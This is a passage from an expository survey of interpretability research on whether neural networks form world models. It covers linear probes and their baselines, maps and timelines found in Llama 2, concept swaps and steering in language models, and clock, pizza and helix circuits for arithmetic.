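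In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes had higher selectivity than nonlinear ones at similar accuracy. This is one reason researchers prefer linear probes, and why Nanda and colleagues' result strengthened the case that Othello-GPT represents the board.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need a baseline but objected to using the control task as one. In real sentences, "love" can be a noun or a verb, while in the control task it always has the same label. The best solution to the control task is therefore to memorize each word's label, which makes the task quite unlike the real one. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, suggested measuring how few bits are needed to encode the correct labels, given the activation vectors. A probe that needs many examples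 or a complicated rule then gets a worse score, even if it is eventually accurate.

Memorisation is less of a danger with board games than with language. Words recur constantly, so a probe that has memorised "walk" can use this on new sentences. Othello positions hardly ever recur after the opening, and the researchers tested their probes on new games. Garg's floor measures how much of the board one could get from the input without representing the flips, which matters more for these probes than memorisation does.

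### Random networks and the reverse test

A newer objection applies to linear probes too. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out that a linear probe will recover almost any quantity that varies smoothly with the input, even from an untrained network with random weights, if the network is wide enough. Each unit computes a different nonlinear function of the input, and with enough units, some weighted sum of these functions will approximate the quantity.

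They demonstrated this with a simulation in which two hidden numbers determined the input. A linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly from a trained network, and also from a random network once its layers had about 100 units.

To tell the two cases apart, the researchers reversed the prediction. An ordinary probe predicts the hidden quantities from the activation vector, and the reverse test predicts the activation vector from the hidden quantities. The score is

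*R*² (reverse) = 1 − (variation that the hidden quantities don't predict) / (total variation in the activations)

Suppose a network has two independent units. One tracks an object's position exactly and has a variance of 1, and the other tracks the picture's brightness and has a variance of 3. A linear probe for position scores 1, because it can give the second unit zero weight. The reverse score, for predicting both units from position, is only 1/4, because position accounts for 1 of the total variance of 4.

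A single quantity can score low just because the network represents many others, so Kutluozen and colleagues also calculate a ceiling. No single quantity can explain more of the variance than the most variable direction does, which is 3/4 in the example. Position explains 1/4, a third of its ceiling.

In the simulation with 1,024 units, the ordinary probe scored 1.00 on two trained networks. The reverse score was 0.99 for the network trained with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 for the one trained without it. For random networks, it levelled off at about 0.2. A perfect probe score can therefore come from very different representations.

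The researchers then tested networks trained on large collections of images. They drew simple scenes with four people and two animals, so that they knew the 12 numbers that determined the figures' positions. For the vision network DINOv3, an ordinary linear probe recovered these numbers with an average *R*² of 0.88, compared with at most 0.66 for a random version of the same network. The reverse scores were 0.18 for the trained network and 0.02 for the random one. They also report the ceiling for one of the two drawing styles, and there the trained network reached 35% of it and the random one 5%.

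All six vision transformers they tested scored higher than their random versions on these scenes. On photographs of faces, two of them reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling, compared with 7% to 11% for random versions. But on two standard sets of simpler images, the trained networks sometimes had lower reverse scores than the random ones, partly because the random networks' activations varied in very few directions.

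They also fitted probes on scenes in one drawing style and tested them on the other. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the random version. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that training adds real structure, but that the positions are far from dominating the representation. Larger versions of DINOv3 gave more accurate probes and lower reverse scores, which suggests that they represented more information other than the positions.

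The reverse test requires more than most people mean by a world model. A network could represent a board perfectly and use that representation for every move, yet fail the test because it also represents many other things. It would also score low if it encoded a quantity accurately but along a curve. The test is most useful for checking the assumption that a successful probe has found one of the main ways a network organises its inputs.

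Random features probably don't explain the Othello results. When Othello-GPT had random weights, even a nonlinear probe of its 512-number activation vectors got about a quarter of the squares wrong. A much wider random network might do better, but probes were more accurate on the trained network, which had the same width. Random features also wouldn't explain why editing the board state in the trained network's activations leads it to predict moves that are legal on the edited board.

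Kutluozen and colleagues haven't applied their tests to game-playing networks. They expect that if a representation fails the tests, edits based on its probe will work in familiar situations but become unreliable in unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues' edits on impossible boards partly test this prediction for Othello-GPT. Those edits worked at least as well as edits on ordinary boards, though each changed only one square.

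## What has been found inside large language models

The Othello and Rubik's cube networks each learned about one small world, whose exact state a short program can compute. A large language model trains on text about almost everything, and nobody can write down the full state of the world behind that text. Researchers therefore choose a few known facts, such as the locations of cities, and look for them inside the model.

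### A map and a timeline in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama 2, a family of openly available language models. They collected about 187,000 names and headlines, ran each through the model, and fitted linear probes to the activation vectors at the end of the name to predict latitude and longitude or a date. The table gives the results for the largest model, with 70 billion weights, on names not used to fit the probes.

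| What the probe predicted | Number of names | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 |
| Location of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 |
| Location of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 |
| Date of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 |

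Nonlinear probes did hardly any better. Asking the model for the location before giving the name also made almost no difference, so the model seems to retrieve this information even when not asked.

A probe can fit well even if the model has no map, though. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country and no other information about location. A latitude probe could give the French direction a weight of 46 and the Egyptian direction a weight of 27, roughly the latitudes of those countries. It would then place every French town at 46 degrees north and still score well, but the latitudes would come from the probe's weights, not from the model.

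Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem and tested it by leaving out one country at a time when fitting the probe. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than it put the place itself, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the largest model, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the probe had no examples from the country. The probe usually got the missing country's position relative to the others roughly right, but not its coordinates. They call this weak evidence for a map, because the model might instead have directions for larger regions that contain several countries. Leaving out a century of historical figures hardly changed the error.

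They also found single units whose activity tracked location or date for every kind of name. In the smallest Llama 2 model, they held one "time" unit at different values while the model completed phrases ending in "was written in 19". This changed the decade it predicted for a famous song, film and book. Switching off one "space" unit worsened the model's predictions most where the next word was "Europe", and switching off another worsened them mainly in descriptions of tropical climates.

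Gurnee and Tegmark regard such units as very strong evidence that the model uses its representations of space and time. The time unit supports this, but only for three titles. The space units are less convincing because a unit that matters mostly before the word "Europe" could represent a continent rather than a coordinate.

### What word counts already contain

Li and colleagues point out that word counts can also produce a rough map, so the map in Llama 2 may not be "learned" in their sense. Towns in the same region tend to appear in text with the same languages, rivers and currencies, and vectors built from these counts will put the towns close together.

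Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested the objection on the places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark used. The first comparison used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and fitted the same kind of probe to the averages, without running any network on the names. The average is the same for Paris in France and Paris in Texas, so a second comparison used a static vector for each Wikipedia article. The table covers the names that have an article vector.

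| Representation | *R*², latitude | Median error, places | *R*², year of death | Median error, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 0.48 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Article vector | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | 0.89 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The probes on static vectors could be using how close place names are to particular words. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "organising", while names of western places are closer to the names of American universities.

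The article vectors explain almost as much of the timeline as Llama 2 does, but they are much worse at locating places. Barenholtz argues that most of Llama 2's advantage comes from assigning places to the right country. Putting every place at the average coordinates of its country gives an *R*² of 0.96 for latitude, which is higher than Llama 2's. Within countries, the correlation between Llama 2's predicted latitudes and the true ones was only 0.35. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, every representation did worse than guessing the average location. Gurnee and Tegmark's test, which left out a country, was easier because the probe had still seen that country's neighbours.

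The comparison is somewhat unfair to Llama 2, because the article vectors already identify the correct place and the list of places came from Wikipedia. One of Barenholtz's results also suggests a finer map. After removing everything in Llama 2's activations that the country could predict, Barenholtz fitted a new probe to what was left. Its predictions correlated at about 0.55 with the true latitudes within countries. A single probe can do this only if "further north" corresponds to a similar direction in the activations for many different countries. Removing the information in the static word vectors as well lowered the correlation only to 0.46. Llama 2 therefore has some information about positions within countries that these simple vectors lack, although a richer record of word associations might contain it.

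The same check applies to other claims based on probes. Researchers have decoded emotions from a language model's activations while it processed stories that never named the emotion. Using averaged word vectors instead, Barenholtz identified the right emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of new stories written under the same instructions, compared with about 8% for guessing.

### Why counts produce circles and maps

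*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why word counts contain this structure. How often two months occur together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and historical years follow a similar rule. The paper proves that when this holds, a model that learns only from pairs of words will arrange months in a circle and years along a curve, from which a linear probe can recover the date.

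An invented example with four seasons shows how this works. A table scores how strongly each pair of seasons goes together in text, with 4 for a season and itself, 2 for neighbours such as spring and summer, and 1 for opposites. Like the table of animals and plants that Saxe and colleagues studied, this one breaks down into patterns of different strengths. The strongest pattern, 9, is common to all four seasons, so it doesn't distinguish them. The next two, each with a strength of 3, contrast spring with autumn and summer with winter. If a model stores one number for each contrast, spring is (1, 0), summer is (0, 1), autumn is (−1, 0) and winter is (0, −1). The seasons then lie on a circle in calendar order, although the table contained only these scores.

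The predicted shapes closely matched both static word vectors and the activations of large language models. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, the months still formed a circle, because many other words also vary with the time of year. If "snow" is common near both "January" and "February", the two months end up close together even if they never share a sentence.

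This makes word statistics and a model of the world less distinct than the objection suggests. The counts have a circular pattern because the seasons do, so a model that compresses the counts recovers a real feature of the year. The model also receives only a name such as "Dallas" as input, not the counts, so it has to supply the associations from its weights. It has therefore learned something in training, but a probe can't show whether it can use this knowledge for more than associating words.

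Barenholtz suggests tests in which the words and the facts point to different answers. For example, a story might place a town with a Spanish name in Norway. If the decoded location moved to Norway, associations with the name could not explain the change. Interventions would also help.

### Agreement between text and image models

If the geometry comes from word statistics, models trained on similar text should have similar representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) goes much further, proposing that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, are converging on one representation because the same world produced all the data.

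Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures to measure how similarly language models and vision models represent the same things. For each picture, they found the pictures most similar to it according to a vision model and the captions most similar to its own according to a language model, then calculated how much the two lists overlapped. If each list has ten items and three of the pictures are paired with captions in the other list, the score is 0.3. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences left to explain.

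The score also depends on which pictures are in the collection. If only two of them show dogs, any vision model that recognises dogs will pair them, and any language model will pair their captions. With thousands of dog pictures, the models would have to agree on much finer details to score well. People also wrote the captions while looking at the pictures, so we should expect some agreement even from a language model that has learned only which words go together. This measure is therefore weak evidence for a single shared model of the world, though the trend is interesting.

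### From Dallas to Austin

Interventions give better evidence that a language model uses its internal states. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it might only have learned that Dallas and Austin often occur together.

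Most units in a language model respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for parts of the model. The substitute has 30 million artificial units, called features, and only a few are active at a time. The researchers labelled features by examining the texts that activated them. For each prompt, they traced which groups of features increased the activity of which others. In the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The model also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin at the same time.

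These paths describe the substitute, so the researchers tested them by changing activations in the real model:

- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named the capitals of other states.
- Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged.
- Suppressing the features that prepare the model to name a capital made it give an answer that was not a capital.
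- Replacing the Texas features with California features, which the researchers had found using a prompt about Oakland, changed the answer to "Sacramento".

The last test is the most informative because the prompt still contained "Dallas", which has no special association with Sacramento, yet the answer was correct for the new state. The model must therefore have used an intermediate representation of the state, at least when the researchers changed it. However, they chose to present successful cases, and say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

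*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) measured how often such swaps work in newer Claude models. The researchers found a vector for each word by calculating how changes to the model's activations would affect its tendency to produce that word, immediately or later, and averaging over 1,000 texts. They could then swap one word's vector for another's inside the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When they swapped the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector, it answered 6.

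Across 50 two-step questions with randomly chosen replacements, the answer changed as predicted 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the numbers, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then finds its number of legs. This makes it less likely that the swap changed the answer directly because the vector for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8".

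### Reusable concepts

A symbol in a language of thought should be available to many different operations. To test whether a model's vectors have this property, the researchers swapped the vector for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. The model gave the correct answer for China each time. Swaps were less reliable across the full set of 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. Of 192 swaps, 76 worked, and 101 worked when the researchers doubled the strength of the edit. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

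This is some evidence for discrete constituents, since one concept can replace another while the question stays the same. It doesn't show that the concepts form sentences. The method can find "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are connected, and the paper calls this view of the model a "bag of concepts". The model may organise the concepts in a richer way that the method can't detect. The binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt found are one candidate for these connections.

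The results are also a reason to be cautious about probes, because most of what a probe detects may have little to do with how the model answers. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers used the model's average activations to build a vector for each unspoken intermediate concept. They then split each vector into a part made of their word vectors and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer 61% of the time, even though it accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping the remainder changed it 28% of the time.

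Whether the model uses a representation can also depend on the task. When Sonnet 4.5 had to name a famous author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, replacing its word vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When it had to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish after the same replacement. The "Spanish" vector was active in both tasks, but the model didn't depend on it to continue the passage.

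### Steering along a curve

These interventions replace one concept with another. Researchers also often "steer" a model by adding a vector to its activations, which moves them in a straight line. If the days of the week lie on a circle, a straight line from Tuesday to Friday passes near the centre, where the activations don't resemble those for any day.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared this with steering along the curve. They asked Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The model's probabilities for the days also formed a loop, because when it answered "Friday" it gave small probabilities to Thursday and Saturday.

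When the researchers moved the activations along the curve from Tuesday to Friday, the most likely answer changed to Wednesday, then Thursday, then Friday. On the straight path, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. In some of their tasks, unrelated words together became more likely than any single correct type of answer. Distances along the curve also matched changes in the model's answers better than straight-line distances did:

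| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Some of this success is built into the method. The curve passes through the average activations for Wednesday and Thursday, so the model predictably gives those answers on the way to Friday. The researchers also worked in a late layer, where the activations mostly reflect the answer the model is about to give. They got stronger evidence from a reverse test. They searched for activations that would make the answers change in the natural way, and the resulting path followed the curve.

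A circle that originates in word counts can therefore still affect a model's answers. The results also suggest why some edits based on linear probes fail. Even if a linear probe reads a quantity accurately, moving along its direction may produce activations that never occur in normal use.

### Maps formed from the prompt

Most of the facts so far were in the model's training data. A model might also have to build a map of something absent from that data, using only the text in its prompt. Experimenters test this by placing a different fruit at random on each point of a grid, then listing the fruits passed on a random walk between neighbouring points. Given a long enough list, a language model's activations come to reflect which fruits are neighbours. Associations between the words learned in training can't explain this, because the fruits were placed at random.

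*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) responds to a discouraging result by Lepori and colleagues from earlier the same year. Lepori and colleagues gave models a list of fruits based on a grid, followed by a few pairs in which the second fruit was two steps to the right of the first, and asked them to complete a new pair. Both openly available and commercial models failed, even though the openly available ones had formed a representation of the grid.

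Matsutani and colleagues added complete worked examples to the prompt, each with its own random walk and assignment of fruits to positions, along with the correct answers. The examples improved accuracy in nine models from seven families, though the gains shrank as more were added. They helped even when they used a grid of a different shape, so the models weren't just copying positions from them.

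The model failed the task with no worked examples and did much better with 32, but linear probes for neighbouring fruits were about equally accurate in both cases, so probe accuracy alone would not have revealed the improvement. With more examples, the model's map shifted to nearly perpendicular directions in the activation space, and probes fitted on prompts with examples failed on prompts without them.

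The researchers then erased the directions that carried the map and compared the damage with that from erasing random directions. The difference was larger when the prompt contained worked examples, so the model relied on the map more with them. But the erased directions may also have carried other information needed for the task.

The earlier failure is therefore poor evidence that language models can't use maps formed from a prompt. A few pairs of fruits may not have made the task clear, even though the information needed to solve it was available. But a person who had learned the layout of the grid could probably find the fruit two steps to the right without first studying several other grids. These models can form a map without being able to use it for a new purpose.

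## Whether arithmetic circuits are rules or heuristics

Arithmetic is a good test of whether a network has learned a rule, because the correct rule is known. Researchers can test a network on every sum of two small numbers and trace its computation from input to answer. A circuit is the set of units and connections that do a particular job. An addition circuit might apply one procedure to all numbers, or it might combine many narrow heuristics, as Othello-GPT does when it flips discs.

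### Addition on a clock face

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, much as hours start again after 12. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but still failed on the rest. It needed about 10,000 passes through the training data to get nearly all the other sums right too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

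The weights showed that the network adds by rotation. An ordinary clock, with 30 degrees per hour, shows how this works for 5 + 9:

1. Each number becomes an angle, 150 degrees for 5 and 270 degrees for 9. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (−0.87, 0.5) for 5 and (0, −1) for 9.
2. The network combines them using two identities from trigonometry, cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*. This gives (0.5, 0.87), the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock.
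3. The score of each possible answer is the cosine of the angle between it and the result. The right answer, 2, scores 1, while 1 and 3 each score 0.87.

Neighbouring answers score almost as high as the right one on a single clock, so the network uses several clocks, each with a different angle per step. On a second clock with 150 degrees per hour, 1 and 3 are almost opposite the right answer, 2, and score −0.87. Adding the scores from both clocks gives a total of 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for anything else. The network of Nanda and colleagues used five clocks.

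This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing the five clocks' frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, and removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it. This is much better evidence than a successful probe, because the explanation predicts both the outputs and which parts of the network are unnecessary.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this network as having moved from a collection of disconnected facts to the principle behind them. That description is fair for these 113 numbers, because most of the sums were new to the network. The principle uses continuous quantities spread over many units, with no digits or carrying, so a network can follow an exact rule without anything that looks like a symbol structure. But the network cannot receive a number above 112, whereas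 a person who understands addition can add numbers of any size.

The circuit also formed gradually. The sudden improvement came when weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the answers the network had memorised earlier. A behavioural test halfway through training would have missed a rule that was already largely in place.

### A different algorithm for the same task

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59. A standard transformer used the clock method. When they made the attention independent of the input, the network still placed the numbers on circles but combined them differently.

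The network took the point halfway between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock, 5 and 9 add up to 2, and their halfway point lies in the direction of 7. The numbers 11 and 3 also add up to 2, but their halfway point lies in the direction of 1. Since 1 and 7 are opposite each other, both halfway points are on the same line through the centre. The halfway point of every pair that adds up to 2 falls on this line, and those of pairs with other sums fall on other lines, so the clock face divides into slices like a pizza.

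This method fails for numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the one between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network reduced this problem by using several circles, each with different opposite pairs. It got 33% of the sums right with one circle and 91% with three. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's output scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

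The clock method multiplies one input by the other, which attention can do. The pizza method needs only absolute values, which ordinary units can compute easily. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, the networks switched sharply between the two methods. Because both methods use circles, finding a circle in the activations is not enough to identify the algorithm. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that did not use circles.

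*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks share a more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. The networks can share this algorithm and still differ in detail, as two programs can sort a list by the same general strategy with different instructions. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric solution in a network that generates images, so the solution isn't limited to networks that output symbols.

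A circuit can also look disorderly because researchers analyse it in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every frequency, which researchers took as a sign of a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that the algorithm looks orderly when each number is written as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The network multiplies numbers by adding their exponents, as one adds hours on a clock.

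### Heuristics or a helix

A language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text along with everything else, so its method might be less systematic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models, including GPT-J and two versions of Llama 3. They found that attention heads copy the numbers to the end of the question, where units in the middle and late layers produce the answer. About 200 units per layer were enough to produce it.

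The researchers could match 91% of these units to a simple pattern. One responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and others respond when one of the numbers is even or within a certain range. Each unit slightly raises the scores of some answers. In an invented example, 226 − 68, a unit for results from 150 to 180 and a unit for results ending in 8 would together raise the scores of 158, 168 and 178 the most. A third unit, for results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, would then put 158 ahead of the other two.

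Switching off all units of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points on the sums where that type's pattern applied, and by less on other sums. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", neither memorisation nor a general algorithm. In the model whose training they could follow, the heuristics accumulated gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

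Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J and two similar models and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that the models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that circles while advancing in a straight line. This helix has circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* gives the example of 17, which is at position 1 on the period-2 circle, 2 on the period-5 circle, 7 on the period-10 circle and 17 on the period-100 circle.

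Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by replacing the activation vector for one of the numbers with the corresponding point on the fitted curve. In the best layer, this restored the right answer's score 86% as well as the original vector did. Layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, so their claim that GPT-J adds by rotation is partly an inference from that step's inputs and outputs.

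The Anthropic study that included the Dallas question also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated that the sum was around 92. Another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. This method never carries a 1, but it works whenever the estimate is off by less than five.

### Whether the accounts conflict

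The tests behind these accounts measure different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

| Study | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Replace everything outside the circuit with average activity | The circuit kept 96% of the model's performance |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Replace the inputs of GPT-J's most important units with values from the helix formula | About 75% of the performance with the real inputs |
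| Feucht and colleagues | Keep only 28 units in one layer of Llama 3.1 | Accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 86% |

The 96% figure shows that Nikankin and colleagues found the right parts of the model, but not whether those parts are heuristics. Their evidence for heuristics comes from switching units off. They did not replace the units with idealised rules and check whether the model could still add. The test behind the 75% figure is closer to this, because it replaced the units with the formula.

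The last row comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which found a compact addition mechanism in layer 18 of the smallest Llama 3.1 model. Switching off its 28 units, about 0.2% of that layer, reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%. The units form separate groups, and each group computes the sum's position on one circle. Two of the units, for example, compute whether the sum is odd or even. With these two switched off, the model shifted some probability to neighbouring answers, such as 13 or 15 instead of 14.

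Nikankin and colleagues would classify a unit that responds to even results as a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it reads or writes the circle with period 2. Both descriptions are accurate. Units that respond to a range of results can similarly reflect a large circle or the straight part of the helix. Claude's two paths divide the work the same way, with one for rough size and one for the last digit. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) also tries to connect the two views, with a layer-by-layer account of a Llama model.

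The remaining disagreement is over whether the narrow units form an organised whole. For addition in Llama 3.1, they mostly do, since unrelated heuristics would not be expected to divide so neatly by period. The case is weaker for other operations. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important units for each operation were specific to it. When GPT-J had to multiply by 1.5, the helix was only 66% as effective as the original vector at restoring the right answer's score.

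Even an organised method can be unreliable. GPT-J correctly answered only 80.5% of sums of two numbers below 100. The Llama model that Nikankin and colleagues studied had suitable heuristics even for the problems it got wrong, but the relevant units gave the right answer too little support. A conventional addition routine doesn't fail in this way, because it applies its rule equally to all numbers.

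### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that such untidiness is a general problem. Its main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. A small network draws each picture by converting each point's coordinates into a colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input, and each unit's activity can also be shown as a picture.

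The researchers took a Picbreeder network that draws a skull, rearranged it into layers without changing what it computes, and trained a second network with the same layout from random weights to copy the image. The two networks draw skulls that look the same, but their internal units differ. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and some units correspond to the eyes or mouth. Changing one weight can widen the mouth or make one eye wink. The trained network's units show irregular patches, with no symmetry until the last layer, and changing a weight distorts the skull in meaningless ways.

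Kumar and colleagues call the second kind a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network uses separate machinery for things that could share it, such as the two sides of the skull, and entangled because the machinery for unrelated things interferes with each other. They suggest that ordinary training on a fixed goal tends to produce such representations, which would make it harder for a network to generalise or learn something new.

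For language models, they cite the heuristics found in Othello-GPT and in arithmetic, as well as a small test of GPT-3. It correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers all three times, but with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 instead of 9 every time. This is weak evidence for separate adding mechanisms, because a single mechanism could have received the wrong numbers. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake, although they point out that better answers don't prove a better representation.

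The circuit in Llama 3.1 is evidence against fracture, at least for addition. When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses many of the same units for weekdays, hours and plain sums. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activity from the month question into an unrelated sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Across such tests, it gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month.

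The skull comparison has an obvious weakness because the two networks had different tasks. Picbreeder's users could keep any attractive picture a network happened to produce, while the trained network had to copy a picture that suited another network. Kumar and colleagues think this difference is part of the explanation. Symmetry came early in the skull's ancestry, and later generations built on it. The researchers also considered whether the trained network would look orderly in a different coordinate system, as the multiplication networks did, but found similar disorder when they analysed combinations of units and changed many weights at once.

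Later work suggests that the disorder depends on the training method. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures. Its skull network was less fractured than the trained one, but its weights did not neatly control features such as the eyes or mouth. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) found ordinary training can produce well-organised image networks, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns.

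Two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis helped develop a remedy. In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues added a second network that tries to compress the activity of the first. Training penalises the first network for activity that the second cannot reconstruct, which favours regular patterns. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more orderly parts. On division modulo 97, the fastest version generalised in about a twelfth of the training steps that weight decay alone required, though each step takes more computing because it trains two networks.

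That is the best evidence so far that orderly representations help networks learn and aren't just easier for people to read. It doesn't show that disorder causes the failures of large language models, which nobody has yet trained with this method. The network trained with weight decay alone also developed regular patterns eventually, as did Nanda and colleagues' network, so ordinary training can produce an orderly solution if it runs long enough on a suitable task.

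### From one skill to others

The modular addition networks learned only modular addition, with fewer than 13,000 possible sums. Their circuits prove that training can produce an exact rule, but they can't be used to predict what a language model will do, even on the same task. Llama 3.1 can count months but cannot reliably add modulo 12 when asked explicitly. It also sometimes adds correctly and then fails to convert the result into a month. For month questions it got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, copying its internal activity into an addition problem revealed the correct total in 63% of tests.

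This also changes the interpretation of the weekday circle along which Wurgaft and colleagues steered the same model. At the end of the question, that circle appears only in layers 22 to 25, after layer 18 has done the addition on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The weekday circle can therefore influence the answer even if the model calculates the answer elsewhere. The evidence for the number circles is also incomplete, because Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge them about tenfold to steer the model.

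*Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small network trained on five-digit addition that failed on sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry from the last column passes through all the others. Such sums are rare in random data, so a network can be very accurate without handling them. The language models in these studies read each number as a single symbol, so they never had to line up columns. A model that reads one digit at a time needs additional mechanisms, and one that writes out its working can follow the school method for a long sum even if it uses a collection of heuristics for each small step.

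## How facts are stored in the weights

A network has to store facts like the capital of France in its weights, because nothing about the word "France" implies "Paris". Addition is different, since a network that has learned to add can work out sums that were not in its training data. A table of four numbers is enough to show one way of storing facts in weights.

### A memory in one table of weights

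Suppose each country has a vector, its key, and each capital has another vector, its value. To store a pair, multiply every number in the value by every number in the key, as Smolensky did to bind fillers to roles. To store several pairs, add up their tables. With keys *k₁*, *k₂* and values *v₁*, *v₂*, the memory is the matrix

*W* = *v₁k₁*ᵀ + *v₂k₂*ᵀ

Multiplying *W* by a key *k* gives *v₁*(*k₁*·*k*) + *v₂*(*k₂*·*k*), a sum of the stored values, each weighted by how much its key overlaps with *k*.

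Let France be (0.6, 0.8), Japan (0.8, −0.6), Paris (1, 1) and Tokyo (1, −1).

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Paris × France | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Tokyo × Japan | 0.8, −0.6 | −0.8, 0.6 |
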